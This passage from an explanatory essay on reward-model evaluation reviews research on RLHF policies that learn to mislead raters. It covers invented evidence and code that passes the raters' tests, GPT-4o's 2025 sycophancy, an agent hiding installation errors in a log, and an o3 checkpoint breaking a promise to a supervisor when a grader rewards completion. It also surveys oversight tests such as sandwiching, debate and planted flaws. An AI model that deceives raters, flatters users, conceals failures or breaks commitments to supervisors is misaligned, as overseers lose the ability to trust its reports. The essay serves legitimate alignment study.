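Correctness barely changed, so someone who looked only at approval would have overestimated the progress. The raters put in as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs after the policies were trained (558 seconds against 540). But the trained policies defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all of the raters' own tests. In one case, the trained policy's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27%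 of the full set. The untrained policy's program failed the rater's first test, although it passed 58% of the full set.

The programming reward agreed with raters but did not track quality. Its correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two raters (0.63), so by the usual standard of agreement with people it had little room to improve. The full set of unit tests, which defined correctness, had a correlation of only 0.49 with the same verdicts. When the team trained policies on true correctness instead, correctness improved and false acceptance rose much less.

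### What a failed replication changed

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reported serious problems with the reading task. The training code had cut each story to a small fraction of its length, and GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the cut stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded.

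The critics repeated the experiment with the general reward model and a newer Llama policy, gave both models the full stories, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the policy again learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing information therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy. The critics repeated only one of the three setups and did not rerun the human study.

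*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes the original team's reply. The team says that cutting text is common in training software, and that hiding the story imitates people who have no time to check a long source. The second point has some merit, since nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. But the raters could at least look things up in the story, which the reward model could not do, and the original paper didn't mention that the story was hidden from the reward model.

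The false-acceptance figures still describe what happened to those raters, but they are weak evidence that a well-built training run would have the same effect. The programming result is stronger evidence. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if the truncation explained most of the effect.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that approval and misleading language both rose after RLHF. The share of answers with an evaluator's top rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On questions about products for sale, all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers tracked became much more common. The increases were smaller on political questions, ranging from about 4% for unverified claims to 10% for weasel words.

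### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI had a failure of this kind in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to the GPT-4o model, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

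OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. A fuller account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

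Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's fixed evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test (a comparison of two versions on live users) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, because some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, but its release process included no test for sycophancy.

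The company therefore had to choose between favorable numbers and a few testers' impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' immediate reactions, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users rate flattery highly, a policy trained on their ratings will do well in a test that counts those ratings. The fixed evaluations were more independent but didn't measure the behavior that had changed.

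OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates first. OpenAI had already said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback. The company published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the new reward.

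### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also reward the wrong behavior without any mistake in reasoning, because they can't see everything the policy did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this case with an example about installing software.

Suppose an agent has to install graphics drivers and then the CUDA package, and the rater sees only a log. The agent can stop after the drivers, try to install CUDA normally, or try to install it with a command that suppresses error messages. CUDA installs successfully half the time. Installing both is worth 11 and installing only the drivers is worth 1. A failed CUDA installation is worth −4 if the log shows the error and −5 if the error is hidden.

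If the log reports the drivers and doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have stopped or may have hidden a failure. A rater who thinks concealment has a probability of 10% values such a log at $0.9\times1+0.1\times(-5)=0.4$. The policies then compare as follows:

| Policy | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers and stop | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
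| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 5.7 |

A reward model that fits the rater's preferences perfectly will train the agent to hide errors. Hiding errors scores best until the rater thinks there was a failure in more than five out of six cases where the log shows no errors.

A rater's suspicion can also make training favor a worse choice. Suppose the rater puts the probability of concealment at 90% and CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. The best choice is to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1, but the rater values the resulting log at −4.4. Trying CUDA openly is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly, so training favors it.

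Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that looks best to raters but is not truly best must show at least one of two problems when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best to them. In deceptive inflation, raters overestimate the first policy more than they overestimate the truly best one. In overjustification, the first policy gives up real value so that raters underestimate it less. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, a fixed relation between events and what raters see, and raters who choose according to their expectation of what happened. Real raters are less consistent, which probably does not reduce these problems.

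If a developer knows exactly what raters infer from each log, training can sometimes correct for it. A corrected reward produced the best policy in three of four small simulations, once by luck, and the ordinary reward produced it in none. But in the CUDA example, the log of a successful installation is the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so even unlimited ratings can't show how much the rater would mind the suppression. Showing raters the full record of commands and errors avoids the problem, if they have time to read it.

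### Measuring the gap

Testers can measure how often raters approve of wrong answers by having better-equipped graders judge some of the same answers. These graders may need an hour instead of three minutes, the full log instead of a summary, the source documents, a debugger or a relevant degree. They should not know the first rater's verdict or which policy produced the answer.

The answers have to be a random sample of everything the raters judged. Regrading only what they approved would miss the good answers they turned down. The tester then calculates two rates separately: false acceptance, $f_A$, the share of wrong answers that raters approved, and false rejection, $f_R$, the share of right answers that they rejected. If a share $\theta$ of all answers is right, the raters' approval rate is

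$$a = \theta(1-f_R)+(1-\theta)f_A, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \theta=\frac{a-f_A}{1-f_R-f_A}.$$

Testers have to measure the false acceptance and false rejection rates both before and after training, on the same prompts. Suppose half of the policy's answers are right both before and after training, but false acceptance rises from 40% to 65% and false rejection falls from 20% to 15%. Approval then rises from 60% to 75%. A tester who applied the old error rates to the new approval figure would conclude that 88% of answers were now right.

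The same correction works for judge models, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's error rates on answers that people have also graded. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that those rates are the same for different models. In its biology example, several correction methods favored the wrong model with high confidence. The corrected figure is also unstable when $1-f_R-f_A$ is small. In the example above, this quantity is only 0.2 after training, so a two-point error in the approval rate becomes a ten-point error in $\theta$. The change in false acceptance is easier to estimate. With 400 regraded answers at each measurement, half of them wrong, the margin of error on the 25-point rise is about 9 points.

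The regraded answers can also show whether the fault lies in the labels or the reward model. If the reward model's scores match the ordinary raters' judgments but not the careful graders', the labels are at fault, and retraining on more of them won't help. If the scores match neither, the developer should check the reward model first.

Careful graders also make mistakes, but random ones do little damage here. If the careful graders in the example misjudged 5% of answers at random, false acceptance would appear to rise from 42% to 66%, almost the same increase as before. Mistakes they share with the ordinary raters are more serious. If 20% of the wrong answers after training fooled both groups, measured false acceptance would be 56% instead of 65%. Because shared mistakes make the procedure understate the problem, a clear rise is good evidence that raters have become easier to fool, but a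 flat result does not rule it out.

Testers can look for shared mistakes by regrading a few answers with even more time and better tools. If graders keep finding errors with each extra hour, the careful grades are not yet a sound standard. Detecting errors from the policy's internal activity would take less work, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that a detector that worked on a model with a deliberately planted flaw did little better than chance on their trained policy. No available grader will be able to settle some answers, and those need a different kind of evidence.

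## Evidence for goals that raters cannot check

Some answers are hard to judge even for an expert with plenty of time. Nobody can know in advance whether career advice will turn out well, and a long proof may have a gap that every reader overlooks. Raters can still tell which answer looks better, so a reward model trained on their labels may learn to score how good an answer looks rather than how good it is.

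### When looks and substance almost always agree

Suppose the better-looking answer really is better on 98% of test pairs. A reward model that tracks only appearance scores 98%, and one that tracks substance scores 100%. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, the scores fall to 93.2% and 95%. With 500 pairs, the margin of error on each score is about 2 points, which is enough to hide the difference.

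A reward model that tracks appearance and one that tracks substance predict nearly the same data, which statisticians call an identification problem. Collecting more of the same data hardly helps, so telling the two apart requires pairs on which they disagree. On 200 pairs in which the worse answer looks better, a reward model that tracks appearance would score 0% and one that tracks substance would score 100%. With 5% label errors, the scores would be about 5% and 95%. A reward model that mixes the two might score 70%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Finding 200 such pairs by random sampling would require sampling about 10,000.

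Pairs of answers in which appearance and substance conflict show which of the two the reward model scores higher, but not how often such conflicts occur. The main difficulty is that someone has to know which answer is better.

Testing a reward model on random cases can bound its failure rate. If the failure rate is $p$, the model makes no mistakes on 300 random cases with probability $(1-p)^{300}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 1%. If it makes no mistakes, a failure rate above 1% is therefore unlikely, but only for cases from the same source.

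Training doesn't draw cases at random. A flaw too rare to appear in a sample can still turn up during training and become common. Later in training, the policy may write answers that the starting policy would almost never have written, and the 300 cases provide no evidence about those.

### Do reward models generalise from checkable cases?

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that machine learning favors goals that are easy to measure over short periods. A system can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't learn that way to help Bob work out whether he should, because no quick measurement shows whether it succeeded. Raising people's reported satisfaction is likewise easier than helping them live well, and reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime.

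Christiano expects people to build proxies for goals that are harder to measure and to repair them when they fail, which he thinks will work for a while. Eventually, he argues, the systems become too complex for people to see what needs repair. The repairs then also depend on trial and error, which favors whatever is easy to measure. Christiano's argument is about long-run pressures, and he offers no experiment. He also assumes that what a system learns from measurable cases will not carry over to cases that are hard to measure.

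The opposing view is that a reward model can learn what correctness is from cases people can check, and then apply that standard where they can't. One reason for hope is that checking is often easier than solving. It is easy to confirm that a route visits every point of a network exactly once, but finding such a route can be very hard. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) calls a reward model a verifier if it scores every correct answer $y^+$ above every incorrect one $y^-$ by some fixed margin $\delta$:

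$$r(x,y^+) \ge r(x,y^-)+\delta.$$

The paper proves that a model can learn to do this without learning to produce correct answers. A reward model can therefore judge answers to some problems it could not solve itself.

A reward model trained on cases that raters can check might learn to reward answers that are correct, or answers that would convince a careful checker. Both rules fit those cases equally well and give different scores only where the checker can be fooled. Only experiments can show which rule a given reward model has learned.

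### Hiding known answers from non-experts

In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts supervise a model on questions that experts can answer. The researchers hide the experts' answers, give the non-experts some form of help, and measure how close their judgments come to the experts'. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) credits the idea to a 2021 proposal by Cotra and a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. If the help works on these questions, it might also work on questions that no expert can answer.

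In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, questioned GPT-3.5, and then answered again, knowing that the model was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

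Each participant got exactly one question that the model had answered wrongly beforehand, making 192 in all. Participants answered 72 of these correctly. In 20 of the 72, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, and in another 12 the participant made a slip, already knew the answer, looked it up or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40 cases, about a fifth of the 192, people overcame the model's mistake by questioning it.

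Bowman and colleagues reported that people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and unaided people. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed that data and found that on factual questions, participants did worse when they had more than one exchange with the model. Some of the gain may therefore have come from a simple strategy in which people answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy stops helping once the model can answer every question its raters can. Raters in a sandwiching experiment should therefore do better with the model than they would by deferring to it or by working alone, because labels that repeat the policy's own answers can't correct it.

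Debate is a more elaborate form of help, in which two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using little-known scientific and technological developments as topics and Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single advocate, which the researchers treat as a stand-in for ordinary RLHF, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

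The gain from debate is statistically significant, but accuracy started below chance. Judging from the percentages, there were probably about 92 judges, and with that many, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Weighted voting among several judges reached 65.3%. When the researchers asked a related question after the debate instead of the debated one, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be chance. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%.

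*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate as a source of reward labels and cites earlier work on four oversight games, in which every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. A good result with one judge and model may therefore not hold for a stronger model. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' study had also not trained against their judges, whereas a policy trained with RLHF has thousands of chances to learn what convinces the grader.

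### Planting flaws

Testers can also insert an error into good work, so they know which version is worse. RM-Bench does this with short answers, and the same method works for documents that few people could check in full.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure. This suggests that AI reviewers have trouble noticing omissions. A reward model could share this weakness, since an answer can look better when it leaves out an awkward fact.

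Detection rates vary widely with the flaw and the task. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best system found 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers. In *FLAWS* (2025), GPT-5 located 39.1% of errors that undermined a paper's main claims, with ten guesses per paper. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each clinical model always agreed, so the result is effectively 23 of 24 models, with a 95% interval from 80% to 99%. The one flaw it missed was the smallest reversal of a risk factor's effect. Detection rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large the flaws were.

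A judge can also notice an error and barely penalize it. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) gave AI reviewers several versions of 60 recent papers. When five numbers in the text were wrong, more than nine in ten reviews quoted a wrong number, but the score fell by at most about 3 points out of 100. Removing the experiments section and every table lowered the score by less than 10 points with each of the three reviewers. If a training loop used that score as its reward, a revision that added five false numbers but gained four points for better prose would still earn a higher reward. Testers should therefore measure how far the score drops, even when the written critique is right.

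To separate the effects of style and substance, testers can present the same flaw in several styles, as RM-Bench does. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) had GPT-4o write wrong answers, rate how subtle each error was on a five-point scale, and rewrite answers that scored below 4. Each item then came in a plain version, a version with both answers in a more authoritative tone, and a version with only the wrong answer padded to twice its length. About a fifth of the 2,092 items never reached the target subtlety. The ratings also had a rank correlation of only −0.115 with judges' performance, so a model's subtlety ratings are a poor guide to how hard errors are to detect.

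Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors but made 512 comments, and nobody checked whether its other comments were right. The harmless edits described earlier would help testers estimate how often the model raises false alarms.

Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. Litvak considers correcting for missed errors by multiplying the number a system finds in real papers by ten if it catches 10% of the planted errors of that type. This fails for types that no system catches, which are the ones a tester most needs to know about. Even if a system catches every planted error, the test covers only errors that someone thought to plant, and training may produce others.

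### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

Testers can study how reward models trained on checkable cases handle uncheckable ones by withholding some of the labels they have. They train a reward model on easy problems only, test it on hard ones, and compare it with a reward model trained on both. The difference shows how much worse the first model performs without the hard-problem labels.

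*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) used this design in mathematics. One of its reward models predicted whether a solution's final answer was right, another judged each step, and a third combined the two. Unlike a program that checks final answers, a trained reward model can score a solution without a reference answer, so researchers can apply it to problems harder than any in its training data.

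*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) provides related evidence. It compared policies trained with a rule-based checker that had reference answers to policies trained with a judge model that had none. The problems had answers that were easy or hard for a program to verify. The table gives each policy's performance after training.

| Reward | Trained on easy-to-verify problems | Trained on hard-to-verify problems |
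|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 39.6 | 35.7 |
| Judge model | 41.2 | 43.4 |

The checker's rewards were less accurate on answers that were harder to verify, and the policy trained on those rewards performed worse. The policy trained on the judge's rewards improved, which would be surprising if the judge had been rewarding only how answers looked. However, "hard to verify" here means that a program struggles to compare two mathematical expressions, which a mathematician could still do.

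Researchers can also test whether training on open-ended requests improves performance on tasks with checkable answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained a policy on chat prompts alone, using a Skywork-Reward-V2 model as the reward, and the policy improved on both kinds of task. When the training mixed mathematics and chat prompts under that reward model, the policy kept its gains in mathematics and achieved most of the gains on open-ended requests. A reward based only on superficial appeal would probably not have improved mathematics. But a reward model can track correctness in mathematics and still favor superficially appealing answers when scoring advice.

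Transfer can also fail, as it did when Agnihotri and Kapoor's calibrated reward model met harder problems.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) tested its policies on four sets of problems with easily verified answers and two sets without, and used a judge model to grade the last two. If that judge shares a bias with the training reward, a policy that has only learned the bias will appear to generalise.

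Every easy-to-hard test needs known answers to the hard problems, so none can measure accuracy on problems that nobody can check. Testers can extrapolate to those problems on a better basis if they test several levels of difficulty. If accuracy stays at 90% across four levels, they have some reason to expect it to hold at the next. A fall from 95% to 90%, 80% and then 65% would be a strong warning. Even a flat trend on algebra problems is weak evidence about a different kind of goal, such as giving good advice, because the two differ in more than difficulty.

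### Waiting for real outcomes

Some answers that nobody can judge today, such as a forecast or a machine repair, become easy to judge once the outcome is known. Yang and colleagues list rewards that don't depend on a person judging each answer: program execution, acceptance by a formal proof checker, game results and visible changes in an environment. They also separate the accuracy of the feedback from the ability of the policy, because a capable policy can succeed despite a poor reward.

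A tester can check a reward model against outcomes by scoring answers before the outcomes are known, then checking later whether the high-scoring answers turned out better. For advice, the tester should also randomly assign people to receive high-scoring or low-scoring answers. Otherwise, people with easier problems may get higher-scoring advice, and their success would make the reward model look good.

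Tests that measure real outcomes have to be large, because luck affects most of those outcomes. If good advice raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a trial needs about 1,560 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the time the results arrive, the developer may have replaced both the policy and the reward model.

The value of measuring outcomes is easiest to see in programming, because unit tests give results immediately. In the misleading-humans experiment, unit tests showed that correctness barely improved even though approval rose. For personal advice, the sycophancy study described earlier measured only whether people intended to repair a conflict. Finding out whether they did would have taken longer.

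The measured outcome can also differ from the intended goal. A reward model for policing advice might correctly predict the number of reported crimes, but Christiano's objection would still apply because police can lower that number by discouraging reports. It would also be irresponsible to wait for the outcome when a mistake would be catastrophic.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

The explanations judge models give for their verdicts are another kind of evidence. A judge that correctly rejects an answer because it found a false statement is more likely to be right on new cases than one that reached the same verdict because it preferred the longer answer.

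Training a judge only on its verdicts can make its reasons worse. The judge in *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the differences between two answers, marks which ones matter, turns those into a rubric, and picks a winner. The team compared the judge's reasons with reference evidence for pairs on which human annotators had agreed.

| Training of the judge | Right verdicts (%) | Key evidence found (%) | Right verdicts without matching evidence (%) |
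|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.5 | 68.3 | 10.8 |
| Rewarded for verdicts only | 75.1 | 54.1 | 22.5 |
| Rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 77.7 | 79.6 | 4.6 |

The verdict-only reward slightly improved the judge's verdicts, but the judge found less of the evidence and was right for unsupported reasons twice as often. Checking only the verdicts would have missed this problem. Accuracy also rose from 84.2% to 85.4% on RewardBench but fell from 73.5% to 71.8% on RM-Bench, a harder test that includes well-presented wrong answers. The repaired reward multiplies the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons, so it is zero if the verdict is wrong, even with good reasons, or if the reasons match none of the evidence.

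Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, found the same pattern in judges that write their own rubrics. Rewarding only the verdict raised verdict accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9%, but accuracy on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The team then added a separate model that compares the answers on one criterion at a time, without seeing the judge's verdict, and rewarded the judge for agreeing with it. Accuracy rose to 76.7% for verdicts and 65.8% for criteria. These gains can't be attributed to the separate model alone, because the team also rewarded better rubrics.

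The two papers aren't independent confirmation, because they share a lead author, the same four sources of preference data and the same small Qwen3 models. Part of the drop in evidence found in *RIGHTDIFF* may also have occurred because the judge listed fewer differences after verdict-only training, an average of 2.5 per pair instead of 3.2. The fall in accuracy on individual criteria is more convincing, because the second paper measured it only on criteria that the judge listed.

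Qwen language models wrote the reference reasons in both papers, in one case by restructuring human feedback. They also wrote the explanations used in training, so some of the improvement may come from learning to explain things the way Qwen does. Policies trained with the better judges were only slightly better, winning 56.4% and 56.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, against 55.1% with a scalar Skywork model.

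Good written reasons also don't prove that the judge based its verdict on them. The judge could choose by length and then write a sound justification. To check, a tester can correct only the error the judge cited and see whether the verdict changes.

### Which measurements should agree

Psychologists face a similar problem in measuring things they can't observe directly, such as anxiety. To test an anxiety questionnaire, they check whether its results fit the pattern that a real measure of anxiety would produce, which is called construct validity. Scores should agree with other measures of anxiety, such as interviews, and correlate only weakly with unrelated traits, such as reading ability. The other measures should use different methods, since two questionnaires may agree only because some people tick high numbers on everything.

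If a reward model tracks whether research reports are sound, its scores should be higher for reports that experts judge more sound, fall when testers add a flaw to a report, and predict which findings later hold up. Length, confidence and polish should make little difference to the scores of equally sound reports. The table shows invented correlations for two reward models.

| Reward model | Another judge's ratings | Length | Experts' verdicts | Later replication |
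|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Reward model B measures soundness better than A, although its scores agree less with the judge's. A's scores follow length closely and barely predict replication, so A and the judge probably both score reports higher for being long. A developer who checked the reward models only against the judge would therefore choose A.

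Like the reward model, these checks can measure the wrong thing. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) examines tests of whether judges base their verdicts on an image. Testers edit a chart so that the right answer flips, and a judge that relies on the chart should change its verdict. A judge that ignores the chart will fail, but so will one that uses the chart but can't detect the edit. Because a low score can reflect either problem, testers have to check separately whether the judge can perceive the change.

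When nobody can check whether a response meets a goal, every comparison is indirect. Agreement among several methods makes it less likely that the reward model tracks only how good a response appears, but all the methods could still miss the same flaw.

### Why good behavior by the policy is weak evidence

A trained policy's good behavior does not show that the reward was good enough. The policy may behave well because it predicts that a grader will reward good behavior, and it may stop when it predicts something else.

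Suppose a developer thinks a policy has a 30% chance of pursuing the grader's approval instead of the intended goal. If both kinds of policy would pass 1,000 graded tests, passing them leaves the chance at 30%. The tests can distinguish the two only where the behavior the policy expects the grader to approve differs from the behavior the developer wants.

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that studies deception in AI models, created such conflicts in July 2026. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader rewards a feature $f$ and the developer prefers its opposite. The other set reverses these preferences. The measure is how much more often the model shows the feature when it believes that the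 grader rewards it:

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{developer prefers } f).$$

If a model uses a certain coding style 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap is 50 percentage points. The comparison needs two copies because a single set of documents might make the style more common just by mentioning it often.

The team applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then needed the tool to finish its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. The figures for an earlier checkpoint were 40% and 24%. A developer who saw only the results with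 the honesty-grader documents would have thought the late checkpoint was more honest than the early one.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, checks the construct validity of its measure. The researchers trained three models, each to please a different party (the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership). On short Python tasks, the largest gap always favored the party the model had been trained to please. Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained another model to cheat on its tests, and that model had a gap of 86 points in the grader's favor, compared with 33 for the original model. During o3's training, the gap grew in comparisons that involved the grader and stayed near zero in the others, so the model had not become more obedient to everyone.

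These results don't describe the released o3, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The documents also seem to have made honesty more prominent overall, since both fine-tuned versions of the early checkpoint broke fewer promises than the checkpoint did before fine-tuning. The gap is still a better measure than asking the model or stating the grader's preference in the prompt. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognized such a prompt as a test and sided with the user. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected alignment test results.

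The gap shows how far the policy's behavior can count as evidence of what the reward taught it. Neither a large gap nor a small one shows whether the reward model is accurate. The gap can be large even when the grader is perfect, because a policy can learn to pursue the grader's approval.

### What each kind of evidence rules out

| Evidence | What it makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
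| High accuracy on random pairs | Frequent errors on similar answers | Whether the reward model follows looks when they conflict with substance |
| High accuracy on 200 pairs where looks and substance conflict | That it tracks only the kind of looks in those pairs | How common such conflicts are, and other ways to look good |
| No failures in 300 random cases | A failure rate above about 1% on similar cases | Failures that optimization finds |
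| Non-experts match hidden expert answers and do better than by deferring to the model | That they need expert knowledge to label these questions well | Stronger models, and questions that experts can't answer |
| Scores drop sharply for planted flaws but not for harmless edits | Blindness to those kinds of flaw | Natural errors, omissions and flaws nobody planted |
| A reward model trained on easy problems works on hard ones | That it needs labels at every level of difficulty | Problems with no known answer, and other kinds of goal |
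| High-scoring answers lead to better outcomes in a randomized trial | That the scores are unrelated to those outcomes | Slower effects, goals the outcome doesn't capture, and later policies |
| The judge's reasons match the evidence, and its verdict changes when the cited fact does | That it reached those verdicts from surface features alone | Evidence that neither the judge nor the reference includes |
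| The policy behaves well under a grader | That it can't produce the behavior | Whether it would behave the same way if it expected a different reward |
| The policy's behavior barely changes with its beliefs about the grader | Strong reward-seeking on the tasks tested | Other tasks, and whether the reward itself is right |
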